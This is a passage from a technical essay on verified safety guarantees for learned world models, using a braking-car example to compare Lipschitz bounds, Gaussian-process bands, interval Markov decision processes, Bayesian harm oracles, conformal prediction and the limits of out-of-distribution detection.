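In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used a model of how cancer cells and the surrounding tissue cells are arranged in a tumour. The model has three unknown rates, and four summaries describe each image: the numbers of the two kinds of cell, and the mean and maximum distance from a tissue cell to the nearest cancer cell. The simulator left out necrosis, the death of cells in the core of a tumour. When they generated test data with a necrosis rate of 0.75, the MMD values with and without necrosis did not overlap, so the test detected the mismatch almost every time. The MMD was smaller at lower necrosis rates, as expected.

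In a simpler experiment, the network had to infer the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations. With two summaries, the check missed errors in the assumed noise. Two summaries are enough to estimate two means, so training did not push the network to keep information about the spread. Its estimates of the means stayed fairly accurate under the wrong noise, but a guarantee also depends on the width of the posterior. If the true noise variance is four times the assumed one, the reported posterior is only about half as wide as it should be, and the check does not flag the error. With four summaries, the check caught errors in the assumed noise, but the network's estimates of the means under the wrong noise were less accurate than with two.

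Scientists also run posterior predictive checks, in which they draw parameters from the posterior, simulate new data from them, and see whether the simulations resemble the real data. On the icy descent, every simulated car slows down while the real one speeds up, so the check would clearly fail. Schmitt and colleagues consider such checks only an indirect test, because the simulations use a posterior that the mismatch may already have distorted. In their study of reaction times, the neural posterior nearly matched the result of a slow reference sampler when the model was right. The two differed considerably when a tenth of the responses came from simulated inattention, which the model did not include.

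When a check fails, scientists can improve the simulator or switch to a more robust method. Kelly and colleagues describe three strategies: summaries that are less sensitive to contaminated data, modified forms of Bayesian updating, and extra parameters that absorb the difference between simulation and reality. According to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), methods that build robustness into the inference itself often give up amortisation, so they need new training or sampling for each data set. Schmitt and colleagues report that sampling would have taken years in one application with more than a million data sets. A braking car can't wait for new training or sampling, so its monitor would have to treat a failed check as an exit from the operating domain.

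## Guarantees that widen where data are missing

A runtime monitor makes a binary decision, so it switches to the fallback at μ = 0.39 just as it does at μ = 0.1, although the braking network is almost exactly right at 0.39 and useless at 0.1. Some researchers would avoid this sharp boundary by replacing the single learned model with the set of all models that fit the data and a stated assumption, then verifying the controller against the worst model in the set. Near the data, these models nearly agree, so the bound is tight. Further away they disagree, and the bound loosens without anyone having to decide where the training data end. This approach also doesn't rely on a detector that could miss an exit from the training data, because the verification already covers what might happen beyond them.

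### A limit on the slope

The simplest assumption limits how fast the output can change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. Suppose the engineers measured a stopping distance of yᵢ at friction μᵢ. Leaving aside the 1 m of scatter, no function with this constant can exceed yᵢ + L|μ − μᵢ| at friction μ. For ice, the best bound comes from the nearest training road, at μ = 0.4, where the car stops in 28.7 m.

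On roads with μ of at least 0.1, the true curve is steepest at 0.1, where its slope is about 1,147 m per unit of friction. Using this slope as L gives a bound on ice of 28.7 + 0.3 × 1,147, or about 373 m. That is more than three times the true distance, but a car that allows for it will stop in time. If the engineers instead use the steepest slope in their training data, about 72, the bound is 50 m, which is less than the true distance.

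| Friction μ | True distance | Bound with L ≈ 1,150 | Bound with L ≈ 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 32.8 m | 86 m | 32.3 m |
| 0.30 | 38.2 m | 143 m | 35.8 m |
| 0.20 | 57.3 m | 258 m | 43.0 m |
| 0.10 | 114.7 m | 373 m | 50.2 m |

Both bounds use the same data and arithmetic, so the guarantee depends on L. Engineers can discover from data that L is too small, for example if they measure a slope of 80 after assuming 72, but no number of stops on dry and wet roads can show that L is large enough for ice. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to obtain the constant. Engineers can calculate it if they know the dynamics, infer it from a prior distribution over possible dynamics, or estimate it from samples under further smoothness assumptions. For the car, calculating L requires the braking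 formula, which would make the network unnecessary.

A constant large enough to be safe on ice also loosens the bound on ordinary roads. Halfway between two measured stops that are 0.01 apart in friction, the bound exceeds the nearer measurement by up to 5.7 m, which is more than the safety margin of 3.72 m. To keep this excess below 1 m, the engineers would need about 290 stops, evenly spaced between friction values of 0.4 and 0.9. If six parameters each needed a grid this fine, they would need about 600 trillion stops. They could use a smaller constant for dry roads than for ice, but they would have to justify each constant separately.

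### Confidence bands from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process provides a mean prediction m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and researchers have proved that under certain conditions the true function stays within a band around the mean:

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x, with high probability.

The condition concerns the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the chosen kernel, which is the set of functions built by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums. Each function in this space has a norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) states the usual assumption that f belongs to this space, that its norm is at most a known number B, and that the inputs come from a bounded, closed region. Without measurement noise, β equals B; otherwise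 it also depends on the noise level and the data.

Away from the data, the band widens only until σ returns to its prior value. Suppose the prior mean is 19 m and the engineers scale the kernel so that the prior value of σ is 1. On ice the band is then about 19 m ± B, so it contains the true stopping distance only if B is at least 96 m. All the stopping distances in the training data are within about 10 m of 19 m.

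*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes the assumption that f is in the space as harmless in most cases. The assumption fails for the braking formula with the common squared-exponential kernel. Every function in that kernel's space has a power series that converges everywhere, but the stopping distance of 11.5/μ goes to infinity as μ approaches 0, so no finite B is large enough. With a kernel that allows rougher functions, such as a Matérn kernel, a finite B exists, but the engineers still have to find it.

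Finding B is the harder problem in general. According to the same paper, engineers cannot currently derive an upper limit on the norm from the knowledge they typically have, and numerical experiments with an invalid limit led to significant safety violations. As with L, data give only a lower bound. B must be at least as large as the smallest norm among functions in the space that pass through the measured stops, but the true norm can be far larger. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a limit by generating random functions from the data, which requires assuming that their norms and the norm of the true function are independent draws from the same distribution. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) raises an estimated limit as a precaution and lists the domain on which each limit is valid, so it again relies on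 a declared region.

Many practitioners do not bound the norm. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls this problem largely unsolved and reports that engineers have instead multiplied σ by a fixed factor. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning algorithm for robots with a safety theorem that assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known B. In the experiments, σ is the standard deviation across an ensemble of neural networks. A remote-controlled race car running at 60 Hz stayed within its safety limit throughout training in all five repetitions, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the ensemble. For the five braking networks, β would have had to be at least 15 on ice.

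### Checking every probability in an interval

A verifier can also use an interval Markov decision process. Engineers divide the possible states into cells and, for each action, set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of moving from one cell to another. The verifier then searches for the policy with the best worst case, assuming that an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities within those limits at every step.

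Nazeri and colleagues construct the intervals from recorded moves, without knowing the dynamics or the distribution of the noise:

1. They collect all the moves that started in a given cell under roughly the same control input.
2. Around each observed end point, they draw a region large enough to contain every place the system could have reached from anywhere in the cell under the same noise. The Lipschitz constants determine its size.
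3. For each target cell, they count how many of these regions lie entirely inside it and how many at least touch it.
4. They turn the two counts into a lower and an upper limit with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound a probability from a finite number of trials.

If none of n regions touches a target cell, the upper limit is 1 − (β/2)^(1/n), where β is now the permitted chance of error for each interval. With β = 0.000005, as in the example below, the limit depends on the number of samples as follows.

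| Samples from the cell | Upper limit on a move that never occurred |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 0 | 100% |

If a cell has no samples, every interval on its transition probabilities runs from 0 to 1, so the adversary can send the system anywhere from there. The policy then has to avoid the cell if it can.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a goal in a maze without hitting a wall. They used 200 million recorded moves and divided the maze into 12 × 12 cells, each with nine subcells. The resulting model had 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. Building it took about 72 minutes, and finding the best policy took less than a second. With at least 95% confidence, all the intervals are correct at once, so the computed probability is a lower bound on the true probability of reaching the goal safely.

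Even this small test problem takes a lot of data. Spread evenly, 200 million moves give about 1,300 for each combination of subcell and control input, so the upper limit on the probability of a move that never occurred is still about 1%. When Nazeri and colleagues left out the subcells, the regions around the end points became so large that the guarantee was vacuous. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also notes that enlarged regions can add transitions that never appear in the data. The simulator drew starting positions evenly from the whole maze, so no cell lacked data, but recordings from real driving would leave many cells empty.

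A follow-up paper, *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026), estimates the intervals for each coordinate separately. With κ cells along each of n axes, this divides the number of stored limits by κⁿ⁻¹/n, or 250 for ten cells along each of four axes. Across five test systems, the method raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory, but it assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent of the noise in the others.

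The intervals widen correctly away from the data only along the variables that define the cells. If slope is not one of those variables, thousands of stops on level ground at μ = 0.6 give a narrow interval that is wrong on a 10% descent.

### Sets of behaviours for people

Engineers cannot estimate such intervals for everything in a world model. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours without probabilities (Knightian uncertainty) and requiring the specification to hold for each.

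Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the car's path on a dry road with μ = 0.7, and the set includes everything from standing still to running into the road at 3 m/s. A runner reaches the car's path in 0.5 s. If we ignore the car's length and assume it brakes at once, the car can always stop or get past in time at speeds up to 2μg × 0.5 s, or 6.9 m/s. The verifier would reject 15 m/s, however rarely pedestrians run into the road. If the engineers removed speeds above 1.5 m/s from the set, the car's permitted speed would double to 13.7 m/s, but the guarantee would no longer cover runners.

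Unlike a Bayesian average, this check works even if the true behaviour is very unlikely, as long as it is in the set. But if engineers include every behaviour they can imagine, the verifier may not accept any controller.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the data to keep the set from growing too large. They take the worst case only over theories that are still plausible, and compare the idea to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the committee goes by its most pessimistic plausible member. Their check works as follows:

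1. It starts with a prior over a list of theories and updates it with Bayes' rule as observations arrive.
2. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. For a proposed action, it takes the highest probability of harm under any of the remaining theories and rejects the action if this exceeds a threshold.

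They prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest value is at least the true probability of harm at all times and in every context, even if the distribution of the data changes. The proof uses the fact that one divided by the posterior of the true theory does not increase on average, so the probability that this posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

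Unlike the Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds, this result needs no smoothness assumption to cover ice. In the earlier example with five braking networks and the braking formula, suppose the formula has a probability of 1 in 20,000 both before and after the stops on dry and wet roads. That is too low to affect a Bayesian average. For δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.0000025. The formula's posterior is 20 times that, so the check keeps the formula, and the car has to brake at about 118 m.

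However, to choose α, the engineers need to know the prior probability of the true theory, and they don't know which theory is true. If they believed the true theory had a prior of 10%, they might choose α = 0.004. The formula would then drop out of the set, and the check would accept braking at about 60 m, just as the Bayesian average does.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that is easier to estimate. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. If the formula has a prior and posterior of 10% and δ is 5%, the bound for a car that brakes at 59 m is 0.1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

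Another theorem shows that, with enough independent observations from a fixed distribution, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability gives an upper bound on harm. But the theorem requires every pair of theories to predict different distributions of observations. If no training stop is on ice, two theories that differ only on ice predict the same data, so the theorem does not apply.

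Bengio and colleagues tested the check in a simple game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features that are either 0 or 1, and the average reward depends on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the device explodes and the game ends. Over 10,000 games, the check with a small α rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the check with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

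For a 95% guarantee in this game, the theorem would require α below about 0.00005, because the uniform prior gives each theory a probability of about 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem. They also expect to estimate the posteriors with neural networks, whose errors would need a bound.

An unsigned forum draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, objects that the bound has no content if the true theory is not on the list. It argues that for a system used in many open-ended settings, checking the list amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which was the original safety problem. This is convincing for models of pedestrians and economies. For the car, engineers can at least add the braking formula to the list, but this formula omits tyre temperature and the condition of the brakes, so it is not strictly the true theory either. Bengio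 and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior for independent observations settles on the theories closest to it on the observed data. These could include the braking networks, despite their error on ice.

### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to carry doubt about the world model into the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

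(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. 1,000 steps are less than two minutes of driving at ten steps per second. The formula also requires ε to be the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the chances add up in the worst case and the lower limit is 1 − nε, which is zero here.

A single ε doesn't show where errors are likely. Suppose ε is 1 in 10 million on familiar roads and 0.5 on ice. A trip of 990 steps on familiar roads and 10 steps (one second) on ice has a guarantee of about 0.1%, and the ice accounts for almost all of the loss. The engineers can estimate ε for familiar roads from held-out data, but they have no data for estimating it on ice. If they use the familiar-road value everywhere, the formula gives 99.99% for the same trip.

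### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither a smoothness assumption nor a prior. The engineers keep n measured stops out of the training data and record how far each of the network's predictions was from the measured distance. They sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, where α is now the permitted share of misses, they take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval for a new stop is the network's prediction plus or minus this error. With 999 stops and 99% coverage, they use the 990th smallest error, about 2.6 m for the braking network.

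The proof requires exchangeable data, meaning that the old stops and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the network predicts poorly, because larger errors produce wider intervals.

An icy stop is not exchangeable with 999 stops on dry and wet roads. The interval for the stopping distance on ice is 50 m ± 2.6 m, but the true distance is 115 m. Even if the earlier stops include some on ice, the coverage is only an average over road conditions. If 1% of stops are on ice, a method with 99% coverage can give intervals that miss the true distance for all of them.

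Under covariate shift, statisticians can restore the coverage by reweighting the old stops. Each gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

the ratio of how often its road conditions occur now to how often they occurred in the data. The new stop also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If wet roads have become three times as common, errors on wet roads count three times as much. This requires overlapping supports, because p_old is zero for conditions that never occurred in the old data and the weight is then infinite. Taken literally, the method gives an infinite interval on ice, which is correct but of no use for driving.

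In practice, engineers must estimate the weights, and their estimates are usually finite. Suppose an estimator gives the icy road a weight of 50 and each of the 999 old stops a weight of 1. The new stop then has 50/1,049 of the total weight, or about 4.8%. The 99% interval is still infinite, but the 95% interval is about 50 m ± 3 m, which misses the true distance by more than 60 m.

### Whether a very loose bound is worth having

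Critics object that these bounds become useless in the conditions where a guarantee matters most. Suppose the car can see 60 m ahead on an icy road, and its engineers know that stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the 373 m bound for 15 m/s, they have to limit the car to 6 m/s, although nearly 11 m/s would be safe. A power-grid controller may not be able to slow down, and a check that rejects all its actions could cause a blackout.

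Defenders reply that a bound too loose to be useful still correctly reflects the missing data. The 50 m bound from the training slope looks far more practical but leads to a collision. Engineers can also use a loose bound to decide what to measure next. If they tested the car at μ = 0.15, where it stops in about 76 m, the bound at μ = 0.1 would fall from 373 m to about 134 m. The permitted speed would rise to 10 m/s, close to what is safe on real ice.

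The reply is convincing only if the engineers choose the assumption before they see the resulting bound. Someone who needs the car to drive at 10 m/s can either test on slippery roads or choose a smaller L, which is much easier, and the existing data may not contradict that choice. The fixed factors that control engineers use in place of a proven β suggest that such shortcuts are common. An independent reviewer could reduce this risk by asking for the evidence behind L, and should also ask where L applies, since the true slope grows without limit as friction approaches zero. Even with L = 1,150, the engineers would therefore have to exclude some roads in advance, but the remaining region would start at μ = 0.1 instead of 0.4.

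## The case that no system can reliably tell when it has left its data

Data from stops on dry and wet roads cannot confirm the slope limit L, the norm limit B or the prior probability of the true theory. Sceptics argue more generally that any rule for recognising unfamiliar inputs rests on an assumption about inputs nobody has recorded, and that recorded data cannot test this assumption. If they are right, nobody can certify the monitor that a conditional guarantee needs.

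### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a detector receives only the friction coefficients of the training roads, which are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9. No two roads have the same coefficient, so a detector that accepted only recorded values would flag every new road. The detector therefore has to accept some values that are not in its data.

The engineers could be in either of two worlds. In the first, familiar roads occur at every value from 0.4 to 0.9, and only ice is foreign. In the second, no familiar road lies in a very narrow gap around 0.6137, and all the foreign roads lie in the middle of that gap. These roads might have a coating that comes off under hard braking. If the gap is narrow enough, a few thousand training roads would almost certainly miss it in either world, so the engineers would end up with the same data and the same detector. If the detector accepts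 0.6137, it misses every foreign road in the second world. If it rejects 0.6137 as a precaution, it must also reject every other value where such a gap might lie, and in the first world it then flags nearly all ordinary roads. More data would reveal this gap but not a narrower one.

Fang and colleagues proved several theorems about such situations. They call detection learnable for a class of worlds if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest possible error in every world of the class as the examples accumulate. Detection is not learnable for the class of all worlds, because familiar and foreign inputs may overlap. It can remain unlearnable even if they never overlap. One theorem proves this under three conditions:

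1. For every input, the algorithm has at least one rule available that would flag it.
2. The available rules have a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs they can divide in every possible way.
3. There is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when their inputs are continuous. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that some architecture makes detection learnable in all worlds without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions.

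Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the rules, letting the algorithm choose any set of inputs as familiar, and distinguished two kinds of learnability. With uniform learnability, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough in every world of the class. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule, but the number of examples it needs depends on which world it is in. Neither kind is possible if engineers assume only that familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap.

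The same work shows that if a share α of inputs is foreign, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all worlds without overlap. For α = 1%, that limit is 0.99%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 1%. So when foreign inputs are rare, a guarantee that covers all these worlds can barely improve on having no detector.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem, a type of result showing that no learning method succeeds everywhere. It applies to a class of worlds in which arbitrarily large collections of inputs can be split between familiar and foreign in every possible way, with any probabilities within each group. No fixed number of examples is enough for such a class. Whatever number the engineers choose, there could be twice as many road surfaces, so at least half would go unsampled and the engineers would have no evidence about which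 of those are foreign.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

The same two papers contain the best reply to these theorems. If the engineers know that every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, they can accept a new input when it is within τ of some training example and flag it otherwise. This detector never misses a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that under this assumption detection is non-uniformly learnable, and that it is uniformly learnable if the engineers also know a limit on the width of the familiar region.

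For friction between 0.4 and 0.9 and τ = 0.05, the amount of data needed is modest. The interval can be divided into ten cells, each 0.05 wide, and a familiar road can trigger a false alarm only if its cell contains no training road. With n independent stops, the expected share of roads in such cells is at most about 10/(2.72n), so 370 stops keep it below 1%, however unevenly the roads are spread. With six parameters of this kind, there are a million cells, and the same limit requires about 37 million stops.

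Garov and Chaudhuri examine other assumptions too. The table shows what each one permits.

| Assumption about familiar and foreign inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| They do not overlap, and one group has a probability density with a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
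| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The two convex cases concern the convex hull that chemists use as an applicability domain. If nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and a few lie inside it, the hull of any finite sample misses nearly all future inputs, because it touches the circle only at the sampled points. This cannot happen if the inputs have a probability density, because the circle then has zero probability. Even then, the engineers cannot calculate in advance how much data they need.

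The theorem assumes a gap between familiar and foreign roads, but real friction changes continuously from wet asphalt to ice, so foreign roads begin immediately below μ = 0.4. However, the monitor only has to catch roads where the world model is badly wrong. If engineers add 1 m to the safety margin, the braking network's error becomes a problem only below about μ = 0.33. These harmful roads are more than 0.05 from every familiar one, so the theorem applies to them.

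This reply works for friction because engineers can check the gap with the braking formula or a few stops on slippery roads. It fails for camera images because nobody can say how far the nearest harmful image is from the training images. The distance τ then has the same weakness as L, since testing on familiar images can show that the detector rarely raises false alarms but not that τ is small enough.

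### Detectors that measure something else

Worlds with foreign roads hidden in tiny gaps are contrived, and detectors do better on benchmarks than the worst-case theorems suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri think real data may have favourable properties, but they acknowledge that their positive theorems generally do not explain this success.

Li and colleagues argue from experiments that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong quantity, so refining them cannot solve the problem. Detectors that use the classifier's features measure whether an input lies far from the training examples in feature space, while those that use class scores measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known class to choose. An input can come from a different distribution without lying far from the training examples in feature space or making the classifier uncertain.

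In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, then gave it photographs of dogs. Training had never required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. A detector using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

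Li and colleagues also estimated how well any detector could do with a given set of features. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and foreign images, which no real detector would have. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two kinds in the harder cases. They call the remaining error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. When they kept only the feature directions that best revealed a particular foreign set, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one foreign set made the detector worse at recognising others, so a developer could not choose them without knowing what the system would encounter.

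Class scores failed on both familiar and foreign images. Networks were uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, and scores separated these from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A test of 14 networks on three foreign image sets used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the highest class probability wrongly accepted 66.5% of foreign images on average, and three related scores each accepted more than 60%.

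The results for text were worse. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. Its detectors wrongly accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues then tried several common remedies.

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger networks and more data | From a small ImageNet classifier to one pretrained on internet-scale data, with new object classes as foreign images | Wrong acceptances by highest class probability fell from 83% to 56%; more than 5% error from overlapping features remained |
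| Epistemic uncertainty | A Bayesian last layer trained on growing amounts of data from three classes | Detection worsened with more familiar data and approached that of an ordinary network |
| Outlier exposure | A classifier of small photographs | Detection improved on most sets of new classes, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar classes fell by over 10% |
| An extra class for "anything else" | Keyboards and porcupines as familiar, cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class | The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice |

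The result for epistemic uncertainty matches the braking example, where more stops on dry and wet roads also reduce the model's epistemic uncertainty about ice. Inputs unlike the training data do not become rarer as that uncertainty falls. The argument applies only when the data determine all the weights, so it does not cover a Gaussian process with a short length scale.

Density models have a different problem, which is that a perfect model of the familiar data can detect foreign inputs less well than a badly wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar and foreign values both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, but the familiar mean is 0 and the foreign mean is 2. A perfect density model of the familiar values also flags large negative numbers, which are almost never foreign. A wrong model centred far below zero ranks larger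 values as more suspicious, which by my arithmetic raises the AUROC from about 86% to 92%. The right ranking depends on the ratio of the foreign and familiar densities, and familiar data determine only the familiar one.

Defenders can reply that these experiments mostly concern new classes of object, while a braking model predicts a distance, not a class. Li and colleagues want models to keep working on mildly altered inputs, such as scans from another hospital, and not just flag them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that future theory could use a loss that depends on how hard a foreign input is to classify. So a monitor need not recognise every unfamiliar input, but its designers still have to know where the world model is badly wrong.

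### Differences that the features do not preserve

Some sceptics make a simpler argument that covers detectors of every kind. A detector computes features φ(x) from an input x and then a score from those features. If a familiar input x and a foreign input x′ have the same features, then

score(φ(x)) = score(φ(x′)),

and the detector must accept both or flag both. No choice of score or threshold can recover a difference that φ has removed. Developers can reduce the problem with features from very large vision models, which capture much of the variation that people already know about. They cannot prove that these features will also capture a difference nobody has thought of. On this view, a proof of safety in an open world would need perfect knowledge of one's own ignorance, which no system can have.

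One remedy is to measure the missing quantity. An inclinometer would detect the 10% descent whether or not the camera network had learned to represent slope, just as a thermometer can warn of ice. These sensors do not rely on the network's learned features, and engineers can test them over their whole range. This works in a narrow physical domain where the relevant quantities are known, but the sceptic is still right about any quantity that engineers have not identified.

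Sensors can also detect a condition by its effect. At μ = 0.6, hard braking should slow the car by about 5.9 m/s every second on a level road, but only about 4.9 m/s on a 10% descent. A short braking test on an empty stretch would reveal the difference even if nobody had listed slope, and it could also reveal oil or worn brakes. Such a test gives the engineers data beyond the original training set. In the example of the two worlds, a hard test stop at 0.6137 would distinguish an ordinary road from one whose coating comes off.

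For conditions that last, testing them directly is the best answer to the impossibility theorems, because the theorems concern rules learned from familiar examples alone. But a car may reach an icy patch seconds after testing dry asphalt, nobody can test how a pedestrian will react to a near miss, and testing a power grid might itself cause a blackout.

### Models that agree on the data and differ in use

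The detector may also have nothing unusual to detect. Machine-learning researchers call a training problem underspecified when several models fit the data equally well but make different predictions in use. Suppose the braking network receives both a friction estimate and the brightness of the road, and every stop in the training data is on either dark, wet asphalt with μ = 0.45 or pale, dry concrete with μ = 0.8. One network learns to use friction and another brightness, but both predict stopping distances of 25.5 m on the asphalt and 14.3 m on the concrete.

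On wet concrete with μ = 0.45, the first network still predicts 25.5 m, but the second predicts 14.3 m. A car using the second would start braking about 18 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 8 m/s. More stops on the original two surfaces could not show which network is right, and both would get the same score on a held-out test from those surfaces. A simple range check would not flag wet concrete either, because it lies inside the box, in a corner with no training data.

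An ensemble would reveal the problem only if some of its members used friction and others used brightness. Engineers can also search for equally accurate models that disagree, then measure what happens where they do. Here, one stop on wet concrete would show which kind of model is right. The method works well when measurements are easy to make and the candidate models include a good one.

### Proofs about models and claims about the world

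Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises a broader objection to proving that physical systems are safe. He argues that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules and symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. In his example, engineers used formal tools to rule out design errors in part of the Mars rover Perseverance's landing system, but the proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. Dickson expects formal methods to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of real behaviour over short periods.

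Dickson considers the problem worse for the threats that most concern AI safety researchers. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence does in the human body. He points out that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, lists Dickson's essay as one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson also claims that most advocates promise failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe corrects this in a comment, explaining that the specification can include probabilities of harm and that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate. The braking car's bound of 1 in 10,000 is an example. Dickson's main objection still applies, because the probability comes from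 the world model.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports runtime monitoring but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection is fair against an unconditional guarantee. A conditional guarantee, however, needs a monitor to detect when the system has left its data, and it already accounts for the exits the monitor misses. Engineers can measure the share of missed exits for ice and slopes, but not for every possible DNA sequence or every reaction of a population. For such uses, none of the replies above provides a monitor that anyone could certify.

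## What counts as inside the training data in high dimensions

A conditional guarantee needs a region and a rule for which inputs lie inside it. When friction was the car's only input, the region was the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. With more inputs, there are several ways to define "inside". These definitions can give different results for the same input, and some become useless once inputs have dozens of dimensions.

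Suppose the engineers measure friction (μ) and speed in 1,000 stops. Of these, 50 are on wet roads, with μ between 0.4 and 0.5 and speeds of 5 to 10 m/s. The other 950 are on dry roads, with μ between 0.7 and 0.9 and speeds of 5 to 15 m/s. Each group covers its ranges evenly. The table shows how seven definitions classify three new stops.

| Definition of "inside" | Wet road, μ = 0.45, 8 m/s | Fast on a wet road, μ = 0.45, 14 m/s | Damp road, μ = 0.6, 8 m/s |
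|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each variable | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Convex hull | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Support | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Densest 95% of the data | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Typical set holding 95% | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Closeness in feature space | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Combinations of factors | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The density threshold rejects every wet road because wet stops make up only 5% of the data and are more thinly spread than dry ones. In two dimensions, the typical set gives the same results. The feature-space row assumes that the network's last hidden layer computes the stopping distance. The stop on the damp road takes 5.4 m, like many dry stops in the data, while the fast wet stop takes 22 m, more than any of them. For combinations, the engineers split friction into two bands at 0.65 and speed into two at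 10 m/s, and accept a stop if the data contain one with the same pair of bands.

The support gives the results most engineers would want, but they cannot observe it, and a finite sample can miss a gap in it, as the example of the two worlds showed. The support can also be far too large. If the friction sensor has normally distributed errors, every reading is possible, so the support is the whole number line and includes the readings for ice.

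### Ranges and empty corners

Engineers can easily check ranges, but the box they form can be almost empty. A disc that touches all four sides of a square fills 79% of it. In six dimensions, a ball that touches every face of a box fills 8% of it. In ten dimensions, the share is

π⁵ / (5! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.25%.

If the training data fill only this ball, 99.75% of the declared domain contains no data, even though every variable there is within its range. The corners of the domain are √10 (about 3.2) times as far from the centre as the middle of each face.

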